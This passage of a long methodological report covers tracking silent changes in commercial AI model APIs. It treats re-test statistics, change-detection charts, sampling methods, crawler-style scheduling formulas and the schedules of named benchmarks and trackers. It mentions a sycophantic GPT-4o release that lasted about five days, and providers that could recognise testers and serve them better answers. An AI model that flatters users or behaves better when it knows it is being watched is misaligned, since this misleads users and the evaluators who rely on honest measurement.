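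These tests can also miss real changes. The two cheapest methods check only the first token, so they can miss a change that shortens long answers or affects the tenth turn of a conversation. They are also poor at detecting faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's servers misrouted 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a monitor that sent 24 requests a day would have had about an 18% chance of hitting the fault on a given day, and one odd reply among 24 would barely change an average. All three methods assume that the provider handles test requests the same way as other requests.

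Logprob tracking is also limited to endpoints that return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues got replies from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers, and only 164 of those endpoints (23%) returned logprobs. B3IT can test many of the rest. The cost of both methods depends on whether the provider accepts requests for a single output token. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices used in the comparison, this minimum raises the yearly cost of hourly logprob tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still far less than the cost of one run of most benchmarks.

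## How many questions to ask and how often: the statistics and the cost

An evaluator has to run a wave to learn whether an API got better or worse, because a change detector can't show this. The evaluator must decide how many questions to ask and how long to wait before asking them again.

### Why two waves should use the same questions

Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions in March and the same 1,000 in September. Give each question +1 if the API went from wrong to right, −1 if it went from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. If f is the share fixed and b the share newly wrong, the average is f − b, which is the change in accuracy. The average of the squares is f + b. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

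standard error of the change = √((f + b − (f − b)²) / n).

With a different set of questions in September, the errors of the two waves add up instead. If accuracy is p in both,

standard error of the change = √(2p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose an API is about 80% accurate and 5% of its answers change between right and wrong from one test to the next. With about 1,000 questions per test, the standard error of the measured change in accuracy is 0.7 percentage points if both tests use the same questions and 1.8 if they use separate ones.

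A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. To meet it, the true shift must be at least about 2.8 standard errors. A result counts as a change if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and a true shift 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold will produce such a result 80% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the evaluator can detect a shift of 2 points by reusing the same questions, but the shift must be at least 5 points if each wave uses a new set. Detecting a 2-point shift with separate sets would take about 6,300 questions per wave.

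The table gives the smallest detectable shift, in percentage points.

| Questions per wave | Same questions, 5% change | Same questions, 10% change | Same questions, 20% change | Separate questions, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Reusing questions helps less as more answers switch between right and wrong. If both tests score 80%, the advantage disappears when 32% of answers switch, which is the share expected if the two sets of results were unrelated.

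An evaluator can also check for a shift with McNemar's test, which compares the number of fixes with the number of new errors. If an update makes the API neither better nor worse overall, each changed answer is as likely to be a fix as a new error. With 50 changed answers, a split of 15 fixes and 35 new errors has a p-value below 1%. The test requires the individual answers from March, not just the accuracy figure.

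### Related questions and repeated answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error next to every score and comparing models question by question when they took the same test. In his worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and he advises that new tests contain at least 1,000. A model usually agrees more with its updated version than with an unrelated model, so a re-test of that size can often detect a difference smaller than 3 points.

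These figures assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34, making the test about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. The same correction applies to the change between two waves, because an update that helps with one question about a passage may help with the others.

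Asking each question several times reduces the part of the error that comes from the model's randomness. Miller calculates that, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But ten answers per question cost ten times as much, and using the same number of requests to ask 1,980 different questions once each would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 4.2 points. Repetition is more useful when good questions are scarce, as with AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

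Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In a re-test, a temperature of zero stops most random changes between waves, but it can also hide real changes. If the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly falls from 90% to 60%, it will still give the right answer every time at temperature zero, but customers who use a higher temperature will see four times as many errors on that question.

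### Testing an unchanged model against itself

A formula can give the wrong standard error if the questions overlap or the service varies in a way the evaluator didn't anticipate. A null test checks for this by running the complete test twice on an unchanged model, so that any difference between the two results is noise.

Kaplan ran null tests, which compare two runs of the same configuration, on 40 configurations of two small open-weight models, including versions he had fine-tuned. On questions testing whether the model would turn down money, access or influence that its task didn't require, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A 95% interval for the difference should exclude zero in about 2 of 40 null tests, and his did in exactly 2. One interval excluded zero on questions about accepting human oversight, and none did on harmful requests. Forty comparisons are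 too few to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one, but if his intervals had been half as wide as they should be, about 13 would have excluded zero.

The smallest drift he could detect depended on the model as well as the number of questions. He used 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings, and counted only the 30 questions as independent. Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer about 95% of the time when it reasoned first, which left little room for random variation, so he could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer about 85% of the time, and the smallest detectable shift rose to between 6.5 and 8 points. On 35 harmful requests, each asked in one wording, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points across both models.

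Asking more questions would have helped Kaplan more than using a better grader. A language model labelled the answers, and when it labelled 600 of them again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Grading accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in his comparisons.

He also found that the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers. Two runs in a row on one machine would miss this variation, and API customers can't choose the machine. They should therefore run the null test on several days, during a period when a cheap detector shows no change. Kaplan's method applies to commercial APIs, but he didn't test any, so his detection limits don't apply to them directly.

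An evaluator who finds no significant change should also report how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan uses the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Suppose an update fixes 25 of 1,000 answers and breaks another 25. The measured change is zero and its standard error is 0.7 points, so the range runs from −1.2 to +1.2 points. The evaluator can then write that accuracy probably moved by less than 1.2 points, which is more useful than "no significant change".

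### False alarms from frequent tests

An evaluator who tests an unchanged endpoint every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate gets about 1.2 false alarms a day (24 × 0.05), or about 440 a year. Chauvin and colleagues measured an average of 0.86 changes a year on live endpoints. At that rate, the evaluator would get about 500 false alarms for every real change.

One remedy is a stricter limit. For one false alarm a year, each hourly test needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 8,760, which means setting the limit about 3.9 standard deviations from the normal average. This works for large changes, but if an update shifts the average result by one standard deviation, only about one test in 470 will exceed the limit, and the alarm will take 19 days on average.

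A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart finds small, lasting shifts much sooner because it adds up evidence from successive tests. Chauvin and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement on their own alarm rule. Let z be the latest result, measured in standard deviations from its normal average. The running total is

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − k),

and the chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k each time makes the total fall back towards zero while nothing has changed. In the following example, z measures a fall in accuracy, k is 0.5 and h is 4.77.

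| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result z | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The eighth test triggers the alarm, although no single result reached 1.96, the usual limit for a 5% significance test. A second total, with the signs reversed, is used to detect improvements.

The evaluator sets k according to the size of shift that matters most. In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) says k should be half that shift, which minimizes the average delay for a given rate of false alarms. In an example from SigmaXL, which sells statistical software, k is 0.5, h is about 4.77, and false alarms occur about once every 370 tests, or every 15 days with hourly testing. Raising h to about 7.9 reduces them to roughly one a year. By a standard approximation,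 this increases the average delay in catching a shift of one standard deviation from 10 hours to 16, still far less than 19 days.

These figures assume that successive results are independent and that each compares the API with a fixed reference. Chauvin and colleagues compared adjacent 24-hour windows, so neighbouring results shared most of their data, and any difference faded within two days of a change. For a CUSUM chart, the evaluator should compare new replies with a set collected during the last full wave. If results vary with the time of day, the evaluator should adjust the normal average to match.

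### Choosing which inputs to send again

Some inputs reveal more than others about how an API has changed. Chen, Cai and colleagues use this in *Did the Model Change?* (2021) to make a wave cheaper. They later published the work at a conference as *How Did the Model Change?* (2022). Three of the four authors also worked on HAPI, and the API tests came from the same period.

They estimate the change in an API's confusion matrix, a table of how often the API gives each label to inputs of each true class. For example, IBM's accuracy on AMNIST fell 7 points between 2020 and 2021, and the matrix showed that this was partly because the API labelled more spoken "fours" as "fives". A customer couldn't tell from the accuracy figure alone which digits to check.

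The method, MASA, starts with a matrix from an earlier wave and a large set of labelled inputs. It then works as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into groups by true label and difficulty. A cheap open-source model can supply the difficulty, for example through its confidence.
2. Send two inputs from each group to the API.
3. Calculate each group's uncertainty, based on how often two answers from the group differ.
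4. Send one more input from the group where another answer should reduce the error most. This favours groups that are large, uncertain or little tested so far.
5. Update the figures and repeat until the budget runs out, then combine the groups into a new matrix and subtract the old one.

If the evaluator knew each group's uncertainty, σ, in advance, the best number of requests for each group would be proportional to p × σ, where p is the group's share of the inputs and σ² is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the labels the API gives in that group. Take two groups of equal size. In the easy group, the API gives one label 98% of the time and another 2%, so σ = √(1 − 0.98² − 0.02²), or about 0.20. In the hard group, the labels split 60% to 40%, so σ is about 0.69. Out of 1,000 requests, about 780 should go to the hard group. Chen and colleagues prove that MASA's error approaches that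 of this ideal division as the number of requests grows.

They tested MASA on the 12 pairs of an API and a test set in which accuracy changed by more than 1 point between 2020 and 2021. They counted the requests needed to estimate the whole matrix to within 1%, with 95% probability. MASA needed 51% to 94% fewer requests than random sampling, and more than 70% fewer in 10 of the 12 pairs. The table compares some of these results with the test set sizes listed in HAPI.

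| API and test set | Inputs in the set | Random sampling | MASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google speech, CMD | 64,727 | 15,200 | 1,600 |
| IBM speech, AMNIST | 30,000 | 18,500 | 2,400 |
| Amazon sentiment, YELP | 20,000 | 19,700 | 4,500 |
| Amazon sentiment, WAIMAI | 11,987 | 18,000 | 7,800 |
| IBM speech, DIGIT | 2,000 | 17,000 | 3,600 |

MASA saves money on large test sets. At Google's price of $60 per 10,000 requests, evaluating an API on CMD costs about $10 with MASA, $91 with random sampling and $388 with the full set. But DIGIT has only 2,000 recordings, so sending all of them takes fewer requests than the 3,600 MASA uses and leaves no sampling error. On WAIMAI, MASA saves 35% compared with a full run, less than the published 57%.

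MASA also doesn't use the API's earlier answers to the same inputs. An evaluator who has stored those answers can compare each one with the new answer. If the API is 80% accurate and 5% of its answers change between right and wrong, this comparison reduces the random sample needed to estimate the change in overall accuracy to about a third of the size.

The method works only for tasks with a fixed set of labels, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It is little help with a language model's free text unless the evaluator first converts each answer to a label. It also needs an accurate first matrix, so the first wave costs as much as it would without the method.

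The 12 shifted pairs were a third of the 36 tested and came from six of the nine APIs, though Chauvin and colleagues describe them as a third of the APIs.

### How quickly a figure goes out of date

Suppose an API changes at random moments, at an average rate of r per year, and the chance of a change never depends on when the last one happened. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance that an accuracy figure of age t is stale is then

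1 − e^(−rt).

The table applies this to the average rate on live endpoints and to two of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues monitored.

| Changes per year | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (xAI) | 3% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.86 (average) | 7% | 19% | 35% | 58% |
| 2.2 (Fireworks) | 17% | 42% | 67% | 89% |

The model comes from work on search engines, which keep copies of web pages and must decide when to fetch them again. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, calculate the average share of time for which a copy is up to date. For visits at a fixed interval T, it is

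(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

To keep a copy current 80% of the time, the crawler has to visit a little more than twice as often as the page changes. An API that changes 0.86 times a year therefore needs a wave about every six months to keep the figure current 80% of the time, and about every six weeks to keep it current 95% of the time.

The spacing of visits also matters. With one visit per change on average, a copy is current 63% of the time if the visits are evenly spaced, but only 50% if they come at random. An evaluator who re-tests whenever somebody has time will have current results less of the time for the same money.

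Cho and Garcia-Molina also studied how to divide a fixed number of visits among pages that change at different rates. Visiting each page in proportion to its rate of change always did worse than visiting all pages equally often. In one example, a crawler could make five visits a day in total to five pages that changed one, two, three, four and five times a day. The best plan gave the first four pages between 1.1 and 1.4 visits each and the fastest-changing page none, because its copy would go stale again almost at once. Someone testing many APIs might likewise label an endpoint such as DeepInfra's Kimi K2 0905, which changed at nearly every check in November 2025, as unstable and spend the money on testing other endpoints. The result depends on treating every stale copy as equally bad. When Cho and Garcia-Molina minimised the average age of the outdated copies instead, the fastest-changing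 page got slightly more visits than the others.

### The cheapest interval

Let c be the cost of one wave, and L the yearly loss from relying on a stale figure. With an interval of T years, the waves cost c/T a year. If changes are rare compared with waves, a change typically falls halfway between two of them, so the figure is stale for about rT/2 of the time:

yearly cost = c/T + rLT/2.

The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

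−c/T² + rL/2 = 0, so T = √(2c / (rL)).

In *Keeping a Search Engine Index Fresh*, Grimes, Ford and Tassone derive this formula for pages that Google's crawler refetches. They also give an exact version for when changes are not rare.

If a wave costs $500, a stale figure costs $10,000 a year and r is 0.86, then T = √(1,000 / 8,600), which is 0.34 years or about four months. The exact share of stale time, which the next table uses, gives four and a half months.

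| Interval | Cost of waves per year | Share of time stale | Expected loss per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $6,000 | 3% | $350 | $6,350 |
| 3 months | $2,000 | 10% | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| 4 months | $1,500 | 13% | $1,310 | $2,810 |
| 6 months | $1,000 | 19% | $1,870 | $2,870 |
| 1 year | $500 | 33% | $3,290 | $3,790 |

Testing every three to six months costs within about 8% of the minimum, while monthly testing costs more than twice the minimum. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs, so an estimate of r or L that is four times too high only halves the interval.

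Grimes and colleagues show that re-testing is not worth its cost at any interval if one check costs at least as much as a stale copy does over the average time between changes. In the example, that limit is $10,000 / 0.86, or about $11,600 per wave.

The four speech test sets in HAPI contain 126,770 recordings in total. At the 2022 prices that Chen and colleagues recorded, a full wave cost about $760 for Google, $520 for Microsoft and $320 for IBM. With the same r and L as before, the best interval for Google is five months. Few evaluators need all the recordings. About 15,700 independent recordings are enough to detect a 1-point shift in accuracy, even if 20% of the answers change between right and wrong. Testing that many costs $94 at Google's price, which shortens the best interval to just under two months.

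A wave with a quarter as many questions costs a quarter as much, so its best interval is half as long, but the smallest shift it can detect is twice as large. A customer who would change supplier only after a drop of several points is better off running small waves often. Someone who publishes a ranking of models that differ by a point or two needs large waves and can afford fewer of them.

### Waiting for a detector to raise an alarm

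A fixed schedule wastes money on waves that reveal no change. The evaluator can instead run a full wave only when a cheap detector raises an alarm, as Chauvin and colleagues recommend. If the detector catches every change and raises no false alarms, the evaluator pays for 0.86 waves a year, or $430 at $500 each. The detector adds at most a few dollars. If detection and the new wave together take two days, relying on the stale figure in the meantime costs about another $50 a year. The total is about $480, compared with $2,800 for the best fixed schedule.

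Most of that saving depends on the detector missing very little. If it misses a share m of the changes, the evaluator still needs regular waves to find those, at intervals based on the lower rate mr. The yearly cost is then roughly

(1 − m)rc + √(2mrcL).

If the detector misses 10% of changes, this comes to about $1,300, with a routine wave every 13 months. If it misses half, it comes to about $2,300, with a routine wave every six months, which saves little compared with having no detector. Nobody knows the value of m for commercial APIs, so a sensible evaluator will keep some routine waves. These also help to measure m, since they can reveal shifts that the detector missed.

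False alarms can cost more than missed changes. One false alarm a year adds $500, but hourly tests at the 5% level would produce 440 a year and add about $220,000. The alarm limit should therefore depend on the price of a wave.

Alarms can also come in groups. Google redirected two of its Gemini names on 8 October 2026, and an evaluator who monitored both would have needed to run two waves at once. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), which studies web crawlers that receive unreliable hints of a change, notes that uneven demand is a practical problem because a crawler's resources must match the peak. An evaluator with a small staff or a fixed monthly budget has the same problem and may have to test the most widely used endpoints first.

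### How far the assumptions hold

The formulas assume that changes are random and independent. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this assumption on the web by fetching about 720,000 pages every day for four months in 1999. The times between changes fit the model well for pages that changed every ten days on average. However, *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a study in which most changes to web pages happened during US working hours.

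API changes also depend on the provider's activity and cluster around releases. Providers announce many releases in advance, so the evaluator can schedule a wave for the day after each announced release and use the formula only for unannounced changes. Leaving out the announced changes lowers r and lengthens the interval between routine waves.

The model handles temporary faults badly because it treats a stale figure as stale until the next wave. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o lasted about five days, and after OpenAI withdrew it, the old figures were right again. If a wave coincides with such a fault, the new figure becomes stale as soon as the provider fixes the fault.

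The rate itself is hard to learn from a single API. Several changes between two waves look like one, so counting changes gives too low a rate. Grimes and colleagues describe a correction by Cho and Garcia-Molina. If u out of n intervals show no change, the estimated number of changes per interval is

−ln((u + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

If an API changed in six of ten yearly intervals, the simple estimate is 0.6 changes a year, but correcting for multiple changes within an interval raises it to 0.85. In a simulation by Grimes and colleagues, most of the penalty for having to learn a page's rate of change came in the first 1,500 hours, during which the page changed about 60 times. At 0.86 changes a year, an API would take 70 years to change that often. Evaluators therefore have to start with a rate estimated from similar endpoints, as Grimes and colleagues started with the typical behaviour of 10,000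 other pages.

L is usually the least certain number. A company can sometimes estimate it. If it transcribes a million recordings a year and each error costs 10 cents to correct, an unnoticed 5-point drop in accuracy costs $5,000 a year. The publisher of a public ranking can't make this estimate, because the loss falls on readers who choose the wrong API. *Recrawling and keeping search results fresh* (2009), a blog post about the Google paper, objects that the researchers "simply assume any page that is stale hurts relevance the same amount". The same objection applies to APIs, because a 10-point drop on a popular service does far more harm than a half-point drop on one with few customers. If L is uncertain by a factor of 100, the best interval is uncertain by a factor of 10, so the formula alone isn't enough to choose between testing every two weeks and every four months.

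Many changes also don't harm accuracy. If only a quarter of them matter, the rate of changes that matter in the example is 0.215 a year, and the best fixed interval doubles to about eight months. A detector would still raise an alarm for the harmless ones. To limit the cost, the evaluator can respond to each alarm by first repeating a quarter of the questions, for $125, and run the full wave only if this small test finds a shift. If the test finds every change that matters and nothing else, the yearly bill for waves falls from $430 to about $215. But with 250 questions and 5% of answers changing between right and wrong, the test will often miss accuracy shifts smaller than 4 percentage points.

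## The schedules that evaluators have adopted

### Yearly waves and four tests a day

Published schedules range from one test an hour to one test in a model's lifetime. HAPI was near the slow end, with rounds of testing about a year apart. In August 2022, Chen and colleagues repeated part of the testing, which led them to plan a round every six months. They published a comparison of the repeated tests with earlier ones for two test sets and six APIs. Three of the six APIs had changed significantly, including IBM's name-finding API.

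They didn't calculate that interval, but their result allows a rough check. If half of the APIs change within five months, and changes come at random, each API changes about 1.7 times a year. The formula for copies of web pages then implies that yearly testing would keep a figure current 49% of the time, and six-monthly testing 68%. Reaching 80% would require testing every three and a half months. Six APIs are too few for a precise rate, but yearly testing was probably too infrequent for services like these.

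At the 2022 prices that Chen and colleagues recorded, sending every test input to every API once would cost about $5,200. About $860 of that would be for AFNET, a set of 287,401 photos of faces. None of the three APIs tested on AFNET changed in accuracy between 2020 and 2022. Using a random sample of 10,000 of those photos would cost $30.

The six-monthly plan seems to have ended with the August 2022 wave. In July 2025, Chen and colleagues' public repository for the dataset still described predictions from 2020 to 2022 and listed no newer release. They haven't said why. Two full waves a year would have cost about $10,400, which a university group could probably afford, so the work involved may have been a bigger obstacle than the money. By 2023, three of the group had moved on to testing GPT-4.

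According to Chauvin and colleagues, DailyBench used a version of HELM Lite, a shortened form of Stanford's HELM benchmark, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. It tested five models four times a day, so each run of one model cost 25 cents. Testing each model once a week would have cost $65 a year instead of $1,825. The project also ran too briefly to be likely to detect a change. At 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, five endpoints would average about half a change between them in 40 days, with a 62% chance of none.

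The time of a test can matter as well as the interval between tests. *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* (2026) describes tests of GPT-4o every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in its scores. An evaluator who always tests on Monday at nine can still compare one test with the next, but the scores may not represent the rest of the week. If the evaluator moved the test to Saturday night, a resulting shift in scores could be mistaken for a change in the model.

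### Speed every six hours, quality less often

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models and the services that sell them, repeats some measurements often and others rarely. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it measures each endpoint's speed, delay and error rate every six hours, or every 18 hours if the endpoint's model is deprecated. Until 3 November 2026, the interval was three hours. The company gives no reason for the change, but on the same day it added long tasks that require tools, which presumably cost more to run than single questions.

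It also changed how it calculates the headline speed, from the median of the past 72 hours (up to 24 runs) to the average of the past five days (up to 20 runs). The new figure is slower to reflect a change. If a provider suddenly doubled an endpoint's speed, the old median would have caught up in about a day and a half, while the new average would take five days.

Frequent tests give providers a chance to recognise the tester and serve it better answers. Artificial Analysis forbids this special treatment in its terms and checks for it by sending identical requests from separate accounts. Providers must also confirm on request which model version and numerical precision they are using. Ordinary customers have no right to this confirmation, so a large evaluator can settle some questions that an outside detector does not.

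The company's best-known product, the Intelligence Index, combines scores from nine tests of knowledge, science, programming and office work. Testing one model takes about 6,250 attempts, going by the question counts in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and some office tasks allow up to 500 steps each. The company freezes a model's Index score on AA-Briefcase, the test with the largest office tasks, when it adds the model. At least part of the quality score on the company's site therefore dates from when the model was added, while the speed figure beside it covers the past five days.

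Cost helps to explain the difference. In an older example, *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the company spent $2,767 to run seven benchmarks on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that generated more than 44 million tokens during the tests. Repeating them monthly would have cost about $33,000 a year. At this price, with the rate of change and $10,000 yearly loss assumed earlier, the best interval is about 13 months, and by then many models have a successor. Testing once is therefore reasonable for ranking new models, but it can't detect a serving fault or a silent update after release.

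In August 2026, the company started to fill this gap for open-weight models by launching an index that compares each host's endpoint with a copy of the model that the company runs itself (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On a test of tool use, some hosts of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, while the company's copy scored 37%. The company tests new endpoints as hosts launch them and says it will refresh all results "periodically", without giving an interval. It removes a model from the index when a newer version in the same family replaces it.

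Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the results as dated snapshots "rather than live monitoring". The current version asks each endpoint 500 tool-use questions three times each, 250 hard academic questions ten times each, and 25 long-document questions 25 times each. Each long-document question comes with about 100,000 tokens of text, so that test alone sends more than 60 million tokens to every endpoint. An earlier version asked the long-document questions ten times each. If answers vary as much as before, the extra repeats make the 95% interval about 40% narrower, but they also make each refresh more expensive.

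### Daily trackers and their alarms

Several small projects test models much more often, with far fewer questions. Marginlab's tracker tests Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs. Marginlab started it because of Anthropic's September 2025 report on its three faults, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. In 2026 the tracker was running Opus 4.6, always in the latest release of Claude Code. Because it tests the product, it can detect changes to default settings and system prompts that an API test would miss, but it can't separate their effects from those of changes in the model.

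Marginlab reports a change when the score moves by more than chance would explain at the 5% level. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the thresholds, shown here with the shift that the tracker would catch four times out of five:

| Period | Tasks | Alarm threshold | Shift caught 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 points | about 20 points |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 points | about 7 points |
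| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | about 3 points |

The daily threshold matches the standard error formula for 50 questions and an accuracy near 50%. A single day's result can therefore reveal only a very large drop, and at a 5% significance level an unchanged product would still trigger about 18 false alarms a year. The monthly figure can detect small losses if they last. Anthropic's length limit of April 2026 lowered performance on one evaluation by about 3% and lasted four days, so this tracker would probably have missed it. Running more tasks per day would help, but even 50 a day would cost roughly $100 to $150 through the API.

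AI Stupid Level, another independent tracker, covers 25 models from six companies. According to its *AI drift detection*, each model attempts seven coding tasks, seven times each, every four hours. Once a day, each model also completes four long reasoning sessions and nine tasks with tools. The coding tests alone total 7,350 attempts a day. The site explains its alarm rule in detail but gives no reason for the four-hour interval.

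The rule is the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart. Each day the program takes the median coding score, calculates how far it lies below the model's average so far, subtracts a tolerance of 0.01 and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total rises 0.30 above its lowest point. If scores run from 0 to 1, a lasting fall of 10 points adds at most 0.09 a day and takes at least four days to trigger the alarm. A 5-point fall takes at least eight days, and a 1-point fall would never trigger it. Real delays are somewhat longer because the lower scores gradually pull down the average too.

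The site also runs two short probes every hour to detect sudden collapses. It raises an alarm if the score over the last 6 or 24 hours is at least 12 points below that of the previous week, with a p-value below 1%. In a replay of stored results, the probes caught all 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50, typically after four hours. A fall that large is easy to catch, so the replay is little guide to how well the probes would detect a fall of 15 points.

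On 8 November 2026, none of the site's 75 detectors (three for each model) had an open alarm. This is weak evidence that the models were stable. The operators set the thresholds by trying different values on past scores until ordinary fluctuations did not trigger alarms, and any real declines in those scores would have made the detectors less sensitive. Seven coding tasks also cover little of what customers do with a model. The operators also have a commercial interest in drift, since they sell a service that sends customers' requests to models without an open alarm.

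AI Stupid Level has kept much the same schedule but changed its test. *ASL Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) describes ten coding tasks with five attempts each, whereas *How we test AI models and detect drift* describes seven attempts per task. The detectors restart whenever the test changes and can't raise an alarm until they have ten days of new scores. A tracker that often improves its tests therefore can't detect slow declines for part of the year.

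The site's handling of refusals is worth copying. If a provider declines a prompt, the program records a refusal and withholds the score for that session, so a stricter safety filter raises the number of refusals instead of lowering the programming score. The program also stores the build identifier that some providers return with each answer, and the operators have used it to date two new builds to the minute.

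LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes an even smaller tracker, which sends seven fixed prompts six times a day because benchmarks typically run only once per release. The tracker marks a regression whenever a correct answer becomes wrong in the next run, without testing whether the change could be due to chance. If an unchanged model had a 2% chance of such a change on each prompt in each run, the tracker would record about six false regressions a week.

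### How often live benchmarks renew their questions

The evaluators above mostly keep their questions fixed. Others replace them regularly because of contamination, the leak of test questions into newer models' training data. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2025) warns that contamination can quickly make a benchmark obsolete. According to SourcePulse's *LiveBench*, the benchmark has 18 tasks in six categories and gets new questions every month. Releases were monthly from June to August 2024, but the next came in November and the one after that in April 2025.

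LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so an evaluator can score a model using only problems that appeared after its training data ends. In the benchmark's first results, one of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems from after August 2023, shortly before the model's release, than on earlier ones. The organisers issue numbered versions every few months rather than on a fixed day. The sixth covers contests up to April 2025.

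SWE-rebench, run by the model host Nebius, adds recent software problems from GitHub about once a month. It marks a result as possibly contaminated if some of the problems are older than the model. Monthly renewal suits this test because many new models appear each month, and each must be tested on problems it can't have seen.

ForecastBench uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. It issues a new set every two weeks. But a question about next year's inflation can't be scored until next year, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

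In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) generate forecasting questions automatically from each day's news. They argue that a fixed set of questions goes out of date and can't show how a model's performance changes over time. Daily questions do show this, but they don't separate the provider's changes from the ageing of the model's training data. A model whose training data ended in 2024 lacks more and more of the background to the news, so its score can fall even if the provider changes nothing. To detect API drift, the evaluator would have to compare the API's scores with those of a stored copy of an open-weight model whose training data ended at about the same time.

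Other evaluations run in fixed rounds. MLPerf Inference, organised by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems run a set of standard models. Companies submit results twice a year, and in 2025 MLCommons published them in April and September. A result counts only if the system keeps nearly all of the standard model's accuracy, usually at least 99%, so a company can't gain speed by quantizing too heavily. Fixed rounds give all companies the same deadline and let them check each other's submissions. Because the results describe what a system could do when it was submitted, they don't show what performance an API customer gets three months later.

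### Comparing scores after the questions change

Renewing a test starts a new series of scores, and evaluators may replace whole tests as well as individual questions. In August 2026, version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis contained nine tests. Version 5.0.1 drops five of them and keeps the other four in revised or harder versions. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that an earlier revision, version 4.0, replaced three tests because the best models had largely mastered them. GPT-5.2 led that version with a score of 51. A model that scores 51 on version 5.0.1 has taken a different set of tests, so the two scores don't show which model is better.

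One remedy is to replace only some of the questions at a time and compare rounds of testing on the questions they share. Suppose an evaluator replaces a sixth of a 1,000-question benchmark each month. After three months, 500 of the original questions are left. If 5% of an API's answers change between right and wrong, the evaluator can detect a shift in accuracy of about 2.8 points on those 500, compared with 2 points on the full set. After six months, none of the original questions are left, so the evaluator has to add the change over the first three months to the change over the next three, and the smallest detectable shift rises to about 4 points. The shared questions are also the oldest, so a new model is more likely to have been trained on them.

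Running old models on the new questions avoids that problem. If last year's leader scored 70% on the old test and scores 55% on the new one, a new model that scores 60% on the new test has beaten it by 5 points, even though its score is lower than last year's 70%. This works only while the old model is available and unchanged. Artificial Analysis uses reference models in two of its tests of office work, which rate models by comparing their answers in pairs. AA-Briefcase fixes GPT-5.5's rating at 1,000, and the other test fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's at 1,600. Anyone can keep a copy of the DeepSeek model, because its weights are public. OpenAI can retire GPT-5.5, and then nobody could run it on new tasks to compare its answers with other models'.

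ForecastBench adjusts its scores for the difficulty of each question, so a model gains no advantage from getting an easy set. It estimates difficulty from the results of all the forecasters who answered the question. The method needs some forecasters to answer more than one set, because otherwise there is no way to tell whether high scores on a set came from easy questions or strong forecasters.

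Version numbers show readers when scores stop being comparable, although they don't restore comparability. Even a small correction can justify a new number. When Artificial Analysis moved its endpoint index from version 1.0 to 1.1, it corrected the answers to two of the 25 questions about long documents and updated the model that grades them. Those two questions make up 8% of the test, so the correction alone could change a score on it by up to 8 points. The company calculates an endpoint's overall score only if all three parts come from the current version.

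Changing the grader can also make new scores impossible to compare with old ones, as Perspective's updates did. Artificial Analysis grades answers to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI is about to retire. Artificial Analysis will then need to choose another grader and use it to regrade older models' stored answers.

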